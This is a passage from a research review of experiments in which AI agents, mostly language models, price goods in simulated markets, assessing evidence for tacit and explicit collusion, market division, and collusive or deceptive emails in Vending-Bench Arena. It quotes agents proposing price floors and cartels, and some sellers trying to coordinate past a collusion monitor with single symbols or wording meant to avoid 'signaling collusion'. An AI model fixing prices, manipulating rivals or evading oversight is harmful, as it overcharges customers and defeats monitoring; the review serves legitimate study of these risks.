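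A response of that size would not deter a calculating seller from cutting its price. Suppose both sellers charge $1.92 and one cuts to $1.66, the most profitable undercut, for a single round. It gains 0.074 in profit per potential customer. Based on the estimates for the profit prompt, its rival would charge 2.7 cents less in the next round, 1.3 cents less in the one after, and so on. These cuts would cost the first seller about 0.026, roughly a third of its gain. The agents might react more sharply to a large cut than to ordinary fluctuations, and their plans suggest that they avoid price wars whether or not the rival would start one. The results suggest that the agents are cautious about cutting prices, but they don't establish that the rivals' actual conduct made this caution worthwhile.

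### A null result and what might explain it

Bagaria, Wai and colleagues, in *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, found no sustained collusion in nearly the same market. They used the profit prompt almost word for word, with the same demand formula, two files and 100-round record. Their agents ran on two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, with eight runs per model and 3,000 rounds per run. The agents tried various prices, then lowered them until they settled at the competitive level. Keystone, a consultancy, published the work as a blog post that charts the price paths but omits the averages needed to calculate an index.

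Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more capable models adjust to their rivals faster and so compete harder. The GPT-5.2 result counts against that explanation, since GPT-5.2 is much newer than either of their models and still kept prices high. A result for GPT-4o in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) also counts against it. *EconEvals* is a set of economic tests that includes a pricing contest between two copies of a model. Each model played 21 runs of 300 rounds between December 2024 and March 2025. The contest's score is 0 at the competitive price and rises as prices exceed it.

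| Model | Collusiveness score | Reliability checks passed | Yearly interest rate implied by its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3 of 3 | 7.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2 of 3 | 8.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3 of 3 | 11.9% |

GPT-4o kept prices high in one experiment and not in the other. The obvious difference between the experiments is length. Fish and colleagues measured prices just before round 300. In Bagaria and colleagues' runs, o3-mini took 500 to 700 rounds to reach the competitive price, and GPT-4o took longer and sometimes hadn't reached it after 3,000. Had Bagaria and colleagues stopped at round 300, they might well have reported high prices too. If length explains the difference, the high prices in the shorter experiments would have fallen later, and GPT-5.2's prices should also fall if it is run for 3,000 rounds.

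A long stage can still be expensive for customers. A shop that reprices once a day would take more than a year to complete 500 rounds and more than eight years to complete 3,000, while a program that reprices every hour would complete 3,000 in about four months. Bagaria and colleagues note that prices could stay inflated for some time in industries where firms rarely change them.

Length may not be the only explanation. When Bagaria and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the only seller, it found the most profitable price in just 33% of runs. Eight runs can't produce exactly that share, so the count behind it is unclear. A model that prices this badly alone is a poor test of whether sellers collude. In the same solo test, o3-mini succeeded in every run, usually within 50 rounds, so its competitive prices deserve more weight. But with only eight runs, even if all of them ended in competition, the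 true share of collusive runs could be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The interest rates in the table come from a separate test in which *EconEvals* asked each model to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later. The more patient models colluded more, as the theory of enforcement predicts, but with only three models the order could easily be chance. The theory also can't explain the differences in collusion, because all three models are patient enough to collude. Even if each round lasted a year, an interest rate of 11.9% would correspond to a discount factor of 0.89, far above the 0.39 that sustains monopoly pricing in the Calvano market. Something other than patience must therefore explain why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved differently.

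### Dividing the market instead of raising the price

Rivals can also avoid competition by each leaving one product to the other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in a Cournot market with two firms and two products. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity the firms make of it. In the main runs, each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and each firm's lower-cost product is the other's higher-cost one. A run lasts 50 rounds, but the agents don't know that. In each round, they see the previous 15.

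The researchers measured market division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the index is 0.5 when they share a product's market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. They measured harm to customers as the customers' gain from trade (the most they would have paid minus what they did pay) divided by the gain they would have had under competition. In a run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, two GPT-4.1 agents ended with an index of 1 in both products, and customers kept 73% of their competitive gain.

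Specialising is partly just efficient here, since each firm leaves the product that it makes at higher cost. But efficiency alone would not take a firm out of a product completely. Working through the demand formula gives the incentives in one round:

| Unit costs of the two products | Profit per firm, competing in both | Profit per firm, one product each | Extra profit from re-entering for one round | Lowest discount factor that sustains the division |
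|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 1,444 | 1,800 | 200 | 0.36 |
| 50 and 50 | 1,111 | 1,250 | 313 | 0.69 |

With costs of 40 and 50, a firm could earn only 11% more profit by entering its rival's product market. With equal costs it could earn 25% more, so a divided market is much stronger evidence of restraint in that case. Lin and colleagues also tested equal costs, and they show a divided market with costs of 49 and 50, where the cost advantage is negligible. Many of the six models they tested divided the products, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers.

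Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a product they had left, and see in this an implicit understanding of retaliation. The prompt complicates that interpretation. It states that making very little of a product, "or even none", may be justified if this raises profit, which directs agents towards leaving a market. But it also states that agents can maximise long-run profit by maximising profit in each round, which should have encouraged re-entry. Some of the agents' notes fit the retaliation account. In one, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with equal costs, planned to watch whether its competitor was attempting coordination. In another, however, the same model considered returning to a product it had left because its rival had cut output. An agent that exits at a loss and never tries again may also not have discovered the extra 200.

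How often division occurs is also hard to determine. GPT-4.1 had five runs at each of three levels of randomness in each of two cost settings, 30 in all. The significance tests resample rounds within a run, so they can show that one run differs from competition, but not what share of future runs would.

### Three checks on a high price

These studies use the word "collusion" in different senses. Fish and colleagues define it broadly: learning algorithms collude if they produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed. Many economists also require a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues trace this narrower definition to Harrington and to Calvano and colleagues. Three checks help to tell which kind of high price an experiment has produced.

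In the punishment check, researchers force one agent to undercut its rivals and record whether they cut their own prices enough to leave it worse off, then return to the old price. In the short-sightedness check, they make the agents care only about the present, usually also removing their memory. If fear of later punishment was keeping prices high, prices should fall. The best-response check compares each agent's action with the one that would earn it the most in the current round, given its rivals' actions. If every agent is already choosing its best action, none is holding back and the high price is the competitive outcome of a market with few sellers. If an agent could earn more by acting differently, it is either holding back or has failed to find the better action.

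*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* applied versions of all three to a simulated grid in which four power stations bid to supply electricity. The agents were neural networks trained with TD3, a reinforcement-learning method, not language models. They chose bids from a continuous range and improved through trial and error over 100,000 rounds. The researchers built 18 versions of the market, with and without limits on the transmission lines, and closely examined three that had binding transmission limits and prices well above cost.

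When the researchers forced one station to maximise its immediate profit in either of the two low-demand markets, its rivals lowered their bids, which reduced its earnings. Bids later rose back towards their old level. In one of these markets, one rival left the punishment to the other two, probably because they could punish the station without that rival's help. In the third market, where demand was higher, no rival lowered its bids in response and the deviating station kept its gain.

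To check the effect of short-sightedness, the researchers retrained the agents with little memory and almost no weight on the future. Bids did not consistently fall in any of the three markets, but the punishments vanished in the two low-demand markets, a change that an investigator who looked only at prices would have missed. The agents had been enforcing high bids that the grid's layout already largely supported.

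For the best-response check, the researchers started from the learned bids and let each station in turn switch to its most profitable bid for one round. In the low-demand markets, the switches were profitable at first but then led to a general decline in profits below the starting level. This pattern would be expected if the stations had been passing up short-term gains to avoid larger losses later. The third market did not show this pattern, and the study attributes the high prices there to market power.

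Two of the three markets look collusive, but this doesn't show how often collusion occurs, because the researchers chose markets that looked promising for the tests. Their benchmark also assumes that stations bid at cost. In a congested grid, the one-round equilibrium is above cost, so some of the markup would exist without collusion. During training, but not afterwards, the learning method used information from the whole market, which real competitors would not share.

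The experiments with language models have not passed the same checks. Fish and colleagues inferred mild punishment from ordinary price movements, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced an undercut and watched what followed. To test the effect of short-sightedness, Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that profit is always better received sooner than later. Average prices hardly changed, at $1.685 with the addition and $1.689 without it. If anything, the agents thought more about the future, since their plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. However, the instruction was weak, because even a very patient firm prefers its money sooner. Telling the agents that the current round was the last would be a cleaner test.

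The best-response check shows that GPT-4 agents could have earned more in a given round by charging a different price, but not why they didn't. At the monopoly price of $1.92, the best undercut raises a seller's profit for the round by 22%. When both sellers charge $1.69, the average under the undercutting prompt, the best reply is about $1.57 and raises profit by only 5%. An agent that experiments only a little could easily miss a 5% gain, because its profit also changes as its rival experiments. Missing a 22% gain is less plausible for a model that earned 99% of the attainable profit in most later rounds when it was the only seller. Deliberate restraint therefore seems more likely under the profit prompt than under the undercutting prompt. Warnings about price wars were also more common under the profit prompt.

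### High prices without threats

Even in theory, prices can be high without threats. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm. Over a long run, the algorithm earns on average at least about as much as any single fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. A stricter version, called no-swap-regret, also guarantees that the seller couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. Hartline and two graduate students showed in 2024 that prices end up competitive if both sellers use the stricter version.

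The other seller can keep prices high even if it ignores its rival completely and draws its price each round from a fixed probability distribution. In a simple example, the goods are identical and cost nothing to make, and the buyer will pay at most $1. The seller using the fixed distribution charges exactly $1 in 37% of rounds (1/e, where e is about 2.718) and between $0.37 and $1 in the rest. Across all rounds, the probability that its price is above p is 0.37/p, for any p between $0.37 and $1.

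The learning seller then earns p × 0.37/p, or $0.37 a round, whichever p it chooses in the range. A slight change in the odds is enough to make it settle just below $1. From then on it sells only when the fixed seller charges $1. The fixed seller makes the sale in all other rounds, at an average price of $0.58, so it also earns about $0.37 a round. The buyer pays $0.74 on average in a market where competition should have driven the price almost to zero.

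Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices reach at least a constant fraction of the monopoly price whenever one seller uses a learning algorithm with a no-regret guarantee and its rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Their numerical results suggest that this fraction is at least 74%. They also show that if the learning algorithm has a no-swap-regret guarantee, the two sellers' algorithms can be in equilibrium, so neither seller would profit from switching to another.

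This arrangement involves no threat, but an investigator using the punishment check could wrongly infer one. If the fixed seller began to undercut in every round, the learner would gradually lower its own price because lower prices had become more profitable, and these cuts would look like retaliation.

Whether the arrangement is collusion is disputed. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline says it isn't, because "Collusion is a two-way thing" and a single player must be able to do something to avoid it. He would ban all pricing algorithms except those with the no-swap-regret property, which his team can test for without seeing the code. Roth, one of Collina's co-authors, offers no remedy and points out that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has never been illegal. The economist Mallesh Pai says in the same article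 that regulators struggle to object to a price when they can't point to a threat or an agreement.

Language-model agents come with neither guarantee, so the theorem doesn't explain the GPT-4 results. But it does show that a high price doesn't by itself imply a hidden threat. The very weak responses under the undercutting prompt are at least as consistent with a seller ignoring its rival as with one punishing its rival's price cuts.

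### From silent runs to a base rate

In the experiments with two sellers, agents running on some models often charged high prices in some markets for at least a few hundred rounds, although nobody told them to collude and they had no way to talk. Collusive outcomes therefore don't always require conversation. Even many more runs wouldn't establish how often this happens in general, for several reasons.

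The results depend on the instructions the agents are given. A difference of one phrase raised GPT-4's share of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competitive firms from about half to nearly all. In the auctions, agents earned some profit with one phrasing and almost none with another. Researchers would need to know what instructions firms write to say how often agents charge high prices in practice, and these experiments test only two or three sets of instructions. Their averages therefore reflect the choice of prompts as much as the model.

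The markets are also unusually favourable to collusion. Most have two sellers running on the same model, perfectly visible prices, stable demand and no prospect of a new competitor. Fish and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions, and prices stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated and when one seller had a better product. They did not test the entry of new sellers or longer runs. Lee's markets, which have four sellers, are among the few without communication that have more than two.

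The reported frequency of collusion also depends on how it is measured. An average index doesn't show the share of runs in which the sellers restrained themselves, as the uneven results for GPT-5.2 illustrate. The broad definition of algorithmic collusion counts any run with a high price, while the narrow one also requires that the agents would punish a price cut. Nobody has yet tested that requirement run by run in these language-model markets. The broad rate must be at least as high as the narrow one, and in the electricity study it was higher.

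Experiments in which agents cannot talk also cannot measure how often agents would propose a pact if they could. Anthropic has reported silent price matching among agents, so price matching and explicit pacts need to be counted separately. A count of collusive messages would be zero for every run described here, including those in which the sellers earned close to the full monopoly profit.

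## Market experiments in which agents can talk

Researchers have given competing language-model agents a way to write to each other, without telling them what to use it for, to see whether they would propose a price agreement. In all four sets of experiments described here, some agents used the channel to hold prices up. It is less clear how often they did so and whether buyers paid more as a result.

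### Five sellers facing five buyers

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, ran the same market with and without a chat channel. Five sellers and five buyers trade an unspecified metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot costs the seller $80 and is worth $100 to the buyer, and nobody can trade more than one lot per round. The auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each trade is priced at the average of the two. Opening bids are between $80 and $85 and opening asks between $95 and $100, so nobody can trade until bids rise or asks fall enough to meet.

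All ten agents were language models, and the main sessions used GPT-4.1. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it before the next round. In another ten, sellers couldn't message each other. Buyers couldn't send messages in any session. The prompt told sellers to maximise profit and didn't mention coordination, although the researchers expected capable models to take the messaging channel itself as encouragement to coordinate.

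Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between cost and value, as the competitive price. This is a convention, since with five lots for sale and five buyers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. Above $90, sellers get more than half of the gains from trade, but they could also achieve this by bargaining hard without colluding.

To look for intent to coordinate, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each seller's private reflections, plans and notes from every round, but not the messages, and score them from 1 (very little or no coordination) to 4 (very high). Sellers with a chat channel scored significantly higher than those without one. The researchers plot the scores without giving averages, so prices are a better guide to the size of the effect.

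The scores also need some caution. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself almost perfectly when it scored 500 rounds ten times each (0.95, where 1 is complete agreement), but a scorer can be consistently wrong, and nobody compared its scores with human judgements. Leaving out the messages doesn't fully separate intent from talk, because a seller's notes can refer to what its rivals wrote. Agents also may not act on their plans. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of agents working on joint tasks, found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in writing to collude but often did not act collusively.

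The table shows how each change that Agrawal and colleagues made affected the average trade price. The ranges are approximate and combine the separate 95% intervals reported for each condition.

| Change | Average trade price | Difference | Approximate 95% range | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat allowed | $87.71 → $90.52 | +$2.81 | −$0.2 to +$5.8 | $613 → $451 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 → $91.44 | +$2.81 | −$0.1 to +$5.8 | $536 → $603 |
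| Pressure for profit added | $90.52 → $96.26 | +$5.74 | +$3.3 to +$8.2 | $451 → $378 |
| Oversight added | $90.52 → $86.24 | −$4.28 | −$6.9 to −$1.6 | $451 → $365 |
| Oversight added to sellers already under pressure | $96.26 → $96.16 | −$0.10 | −$0.7 to +$0.5 | $378 → $450 |

Chat affected sellers' asking prices more clearly than the prices they received. Sellers who could chat kept asking for more than $90, and their asks grew more alike over the session, while sellers who couldn't chat stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. But the average trade with chat was only 52 cents above $90, and the difference from the sessions without chat could just about be due to chance.

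The sellers who talked also earned less on average, though the profit figures are too uncertain to establish that the difference is real. They made an estimated 43 trades per session, compared with about 79 in the sessions without chat, out of a possible 150. These estimates come from dividing total profit by the average margin. Most pricing experiments use a formula for demand, but here the buyers were agents who could refuse to pay. In a session with added pressure for profit, one seller noted in round 10 that nobody had traded yet. It kept its ask at $96.77 and wrote to the others, "Seller unity continues to be our strongest tool for maximizing profits." If all five sellers had traded at $90 in every round, they would have earned $1,500 between them, more than three times what the sellers with chat made.

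The comparison of models supports the same conclusion as the comparison of chat and silence, and is about as uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing to lower their asks to secure a trade, while GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more and held out for higher prices. Groups with three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers traded at $89.37 on average and earned $638, the highest total of the three types of group. Mixing models therefore didn't make the sellers worse off, though the intervals for profit overlap.

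Pressure for profit had the largest effect. The researchers added a message from the company's chief executive, who warned that management was tracking the average price of each agent's closed trades and would decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy margins. Coordination scores were very high from the start, and prices rose by nearly $6. However, the average price per trade is not a measure of total profit. A seller who closed one trade at $97 would score better than one who closed ten at $92, so a seller acting alone also had a reason to hold out for a high price. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the high asks may partly reflect this reluctance to sell for less, rather than collusion.

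Under oversight, the prompt warned sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone caught colluding. Another agent scored the messages each round, and if it ever gave the top score for collusion, all sellers were limited to five characters per message for the rest of the session. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with a single arrow, an emoji or the word "wait". One planned a first message that would invite others to share information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Even so, prices fell by more than $4, to slightly below the level of the silent sessions. The experiment didn't test the warning and the limit separately, so it can't show which mattered more. Among sellers who had also received the chief executive's message, oversight made almost no difference to prices.

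### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a faster and more complete form of collusion. The company placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand market, gave them identical wholesale prices, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent pointed out that everybody's wholesale price was 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to coordinate who would serve which niche, an arrangement that would divide the market as well as fix the price.

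Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board listing everyone's prices, and they used it to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion.

Readers can't judge either result because Anthropic doesn't say which models played, how many runs it carried out, how many ended in a pact, what prices the agents charged or what profits they earned. The report of floors by round 3 could describe every run or only a few, and readers can't tell whether the agents respected the floors afterwards.

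The missing prices matter most for the silent version, because competing sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price. Matching at 15 and staying there would be good evidence of restraint, but if the agents matched at 10.01, they were competing.

The same post describes agents that could communicate but still failed to keep cooperating. Anthropic had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the others do, but all of them earn more if everyone cooperates. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

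In Cao and Hu's pricing game with r at 1.5, if two identical agents both cut their prices in round 12, each expects a payoff of 3.5 but gets 2. Each would have received 3 if both had kept the high price. Afterwards, each has reason to distrust the other.

Anthropic attributes the result to the agents' similarity. Agents built on the same model, with similar prompts and histories, tend to make the same choice even when many are available. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a software branch the same name. Similarity can help sellers settle on a price floor quickly, but the floor collapses all at once if they all find the same reason to abandon it. A known final round would give every agent such a reason, but Anthropic doesn't report the game's length or payoffs.

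### An auction scored for illegality

A third experiment covers many more models. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, reports on auctions with three sellers and three buyers, all language models. Each auction lasted eight rounds. Traders submitted sealed bids and asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their bid and ask. Any trader could message any other, including privately. The prompts explained how to send messages but didn't suggest what to use them for.

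Afterwards OpenAI's o3 read the logs and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10 for anti-competitive conduct. The post reports how often each model's agents scored 7 or more.

| Share of games scored 7 or more | Models |
|---|---|
| Over 70% | Grok 4 (75%), DeepSeek R1 (71%) |
| 47–62% | o4-mini (62%), Qwen-3 235B (57%), o3 (51%), Mistral Medium 3 (47%) |
| 30–39% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (39%), Claude Opus 4 (36%), Claude Sonnet 4 (32%), Grok 3 Mini (30%) |
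| 19–26% | DeepSeek V3 (26%), GPT-4o (23%), Grok 3 (19%) |

Many of the sample messages clearly propose fixing prices. A Grok 4 seller suggested that its rivals keep their asks at 91 or more while it asked 90, and that they take turns. A Claude Opus 4 seller congratulated the others on four trades at 70 or more and credited their coordination. The lowest rate in the table is still 19%.

The percentages are closer to a rate per agent than a rate per market. Different models played in the same games, since the post cites a single game as an example of collusion by both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of games in which at least one agent scored 7 or more must be higher, then, than a typical figure in the table. A model's rate may also depend on its partners, because an agent that would never propose a cartel can still join one. The post doesn't give the number of games, so readers can't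 calculate a margin of error for the differences between models. It also doesn't report any effect on prices, so they can't tell how many of the pacts worked.

The scoring is a bigger problem. The post reports no human check of o3's scores, and o3 scored its own agents along with the rest. Some of o3's findings look mistaken. It describes one DeepSeek V3 message as part of a deal with another seller, although in that message the agent asks the recipient to set a bid, which only buyers do. In another game, o3 attributes the same offer, in almost the same words, to both a Qwen agent and a Grok 3 agent.

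It also gave high scores to conduct that isn't collusion between rivals. In some games, sellers could write only to buyers. A DeepSeek R1 seller in one of these told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 32, and undercut everyone else. The high bid and low ask made a match more likely. o3 gave this 10 out of 10. A seller who wins a customer by undercutting its rivals is competing with them, although prearranging a trade defeats the purpose of sealed bids and may break an exchange's rules. Similar deals appear among the examples from the main games, so the rates in the table probably overstate how often sellers conspired with each other.

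The prompt may also have raised the rates. It told each agent that "Your function is solely as an execution algorithm" and that a separate control system managed portfolio strategy and risk checks. Nobody told the agents to collude, but they could reasonably conclude that somebody else was responsible for compliance, which would remove one reason not to collude. A defender of the experiment could answer that trading firms do divide work this way and might write similar prompts. The experiment included no games without this wording, so the size of its effect is unknown, but it could be large, given how much a few phrases mattered in Fish and colleagues' markets. The post proposes testing an explicit instruction to comply with antitrust law as future work.

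### Following a leader and agreeing at once

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found collusion less often, though they did very few runs. Three sellers offered identical goods that cost 10 each to produce. In each of ten rounds, each seller posted a price and sent a short message that the others could read. The seller with the lowest price won the sale, and tied sellers split the profit. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices trended upwards or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more.

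Huang and colleagues ran each of three prompts five times. One run was collusive with a basic description of the game, none with added advice to value long-term returns over short-term wins, and three with that advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona. In total, 4 of 15 runs (27%) were collusive, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 55%. They suspect that the persona raised the rate. Chance could also explain the difference, because if the last two prompts were equally likely to produce collusion, all three of their collusive runs would fall under the same prompt about one time in six.

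Two of the runs reached the same price by different routes. In the first, all three sellers charged 12 in round 4 and 13 in round 7. One then raised its price to 15 in round 9, where it would sell nothing unless the others followed, and by round 10 all three were at 15. In their messages, the sellers announced what they were doing and praised competition, sometimes in the same sentence. One wrote that it was "matching the higher price to stay competitive", which makes no sense in a market where only the cheapest seller makes a sale. No seller proposes or accepts a common price in the quoted messages. This is gradual price leadership, which is closer to tacit collusion than to a pact, although such announcements make it easier to follow a leader.

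In the other run, all three sellers charged 15 in every round and talked openly about working together. In round 2 they urged one another to hold the price at 15 and avoid price wars, and in round 5 one said that this would "avoid any unnecessary competition". This was an explicit agreement, and a competition authority with access to the messages would have had little trouble proving it.

Both groups kept to their arrangement in round 10, when a calculating seller who knew that the game was ending would have cut its price. At a price of 15, each seller earned a third of 5, or 1.67, but a seller charging 14 could have taken the whole sale and earned 4. The sellers either didn't know that the game was about to end or didn't act on it. The human sellers in Fonseca and Normann's groups of eight also kept to an arrangement that a purely self-interested seller would have broken.

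It is also unclear what part the messages played in the pact. Under the rules, sellers choose prices and messages at the same time, so nobody could have read a message before setting the first price of 15. Yet two of the three first-round messages begin with "I agree". Perhaps the agents moved one after another. If not, three similar agents arrived at 15 independently, and the talk that followed stated a price they had already reached.

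### What a chat channel adds

Pairs of silent agents can sustain high prices even when they sell identical goods. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports this for agents designed like those of Fish and colleagues, although it avoids calling the result collusion. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* finds the same kind of coordination in repeated Dutch auctions, where bidders who can't communicate decide when to accept a posted offer. With more bidders, however, the agents went back to competing.

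In a very small market, agents may collude without talking, and talk mainly makes the collusion stronger and easier to see. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) studied two sellers who were not instructed to collude but whose prices still settled above the competitive level. Communication strengthened the effect. When the agents could communicate, they also began to imitate concerns about collusion, according to the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*.

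In larger markets, talk seems to change the outcome. In the double auction, the five sellers who couldn't talk stopped asking for more than $90 after ten rounds, while those who could talk kept asking for more than that. Similarly, in the human experiments, talk raised prices much more among four sellers than among two. Anthropic's case of three to eight agents matching prices without talking would be an important counterexample if the matched prices were high, but we can't tell without knowing the prices.

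Differences in length complicate the comparison between sellers who can chat and sellers who can't. The experiments with chat that report a length lasted between eight and 30 rounds, while Fish and colleagues ran their silent markets for 300. With more rounds, silent sellers might reach the same prices as sellers who chat. Agrawal and colleagues tried different lengths and found that sessions of more than 50 rounds stagnated once bids and asks had converged, so more time would probably not have helped sellers in their market. In other markets it might, and a pact in round 3 would then bring forward a price rise that would have happened anyway. The delay would still matter to customers, who would pay competitive prices until the silent sellers raised them.

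A better test would compare what sellers do after announcing a plan with what they do overall. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proposes such a measure for a planned experiment. It takes the share of seller pairs who both choose an action after both have announced it, and subtracts the share who both choose it overall. A result near zero would mean that the announcements made little difference to what sellers did.

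Even a clear difference between markets with and without communication would be ambiguous, because agents may treat the channel itself as an invitation to collude. A channel that connects only rival sellers has few obvious uses apart from coordination. The auction on LessWrong partly avoided this problem by also letting sellers write to buyers, but the only subject was still the next trade. An agent that needs messages for ordinary business, as in a simulated vending company, has more reasons to write and may propose pacts in a much smaller share of its messages.

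## How often pacts appear in repeated bargaining and simulated businesses

PACT is a benchmark that tests how well language models bargain. In each of its more than 5,000 games, one buyer and one seller exchange messages and price quotes for 20 rounds. Nobody appears to have published data on how often tacit coordination or explicit pacts occur in these games.

Such a count would measure almost nothing. Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $60 to the buyer. A sale at price p earns the seller p − 40 and the buyer 60 − p. These add up to $20 whatever the price, so one agent can gain a dollar only if the other loses one. The profit-gain index doesn't work here because, with joint profit the same at every sale price, it would divide by zero.

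The buyer and seller in a PACT game share an interest in trading every round. After some haggling they may settle on $50 and repeat it until the end, and either might refuse to trade if the other demanded a better price. This is an ordinary contract, although the steady price and the threat behind it would look like a cartel on a chart. The seller has no other seller to conspire with and no other customer to overcharge, so thousands of games without a cartel wouldn't show that agents rarely collude.

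### Whether agents can reach lawful agreements

Bargaining experiments test whether agents can reach agreements at all. If agents often failed to agree even on lawful contracts, cartels might be rare for the same reason.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer and seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The prompts explained the payoffs and how much less a later deal would be worth, but didn't tell the agents what to offer. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have taken 1.25.

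Some agents agreed too readily. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu also cite work by Kirshner and colleagues, who found that language-model agents were more intent on reaching agreement than people are.

Agreement is less certain with five parties, one of which is a saboteur. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had the same five agents negotiate a series of projects. Each project has five issues with four options per issue, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Every agent scores the options privately and has a minimum total below which it should refuse. The agents take turns proposing a deal, and a deal passes with four of the five votes. One agent secretly prefers no deal and disguises its obstruction as ordinary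 bargaining. If it always votes no, any one of the four honest agents can block a deal by also voting no.

| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum | Sound agreements, as a share of all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94% |
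| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% | 47% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% | 42% |

The last column is calculated by treating the third column as a share of agreements rather than of all games, which is the reading that fits the rounding of the published figures. "Reasoning" means that the model works through the problem before answering. Reasoning reduced the number of agreements for both GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok, but it also cut bad agreements sharply for GPT-5.4-Mini and almost or completely eliminated them for Grok.

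Sarker and colleagues also had agents score one another's trustworthiness after each game. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this information helped only when the prompt explained how to use it. The agreement rate then rose by up to 23 percentage points. Members of a cartel could likewise know who cheated but fail to act on it.

An accepted deal is final in both experiments, so no agent can agree to a deal and then undercut its partner. The experiments therefore test only whether agents can reach a deal. Two agents with something to gain from a deal almost always reach one, so an inability to agree probably doesn't explain why pacts are scarce in simulated businesses.

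### Collusive emails in Vending-Bench Arena

The most complete base rate comes from the 2,583 emails that Li and colleagues collected from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena and analysed in August 2026. Each run simulates a year in which, usually, four agents compete, each with a vending machine at the same location. An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate, and drops out after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. Agents can see their rivals' prices and stock, send them money or goods, and email them one at a time. They have many ordinary reasons to write, such as buying stock from a rival or sharing a supplier's name.

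Nobody asked the agents to collude or told them not to. Li and colleagues searched the archived instructions for words related to deception and collusion, and found none in the 52 of 58 files that were machine-readable. The rate is therefore a base rate in the sense used here. It covers 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers classified the emails in three stages, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge first assigned each email to one of 12 categories, with the identities of the sending and receiving models hidden. It then extracted factual claims about prices, stock, past payments and the like, and a program compared them with the simulator's records. Finally, the judge read a summary of the sender's reasoning from just before the email was sent and looked for signs of intent.

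| Final label | Emails | Share of all emails |
|---|---|---|
| False factual claim | 211 | 8.2% |
| Collusion, explicit or tacit | about 68 | about 2.6% |
| Manipulation or threat | about 46 | about 1.8% |
| All misaligned emails | 325 | 12.6% |

Li and colleagues state that collusion makes up about 21% of the misaligned emails, and the second and third rows are based on that figure. Their chart shows explicit and tacit collusion separately for each model, but their text gives only the combined share. The 2.6% therefore includes firm proposals, acceptances and hints.

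They also don't report how many runs contained collusion. After they excluded the false claims, 17 of the 20 runs still contained misconduct. Some of it was manipulation or threats, so by their final labels, at most 17 runs contained collusion.

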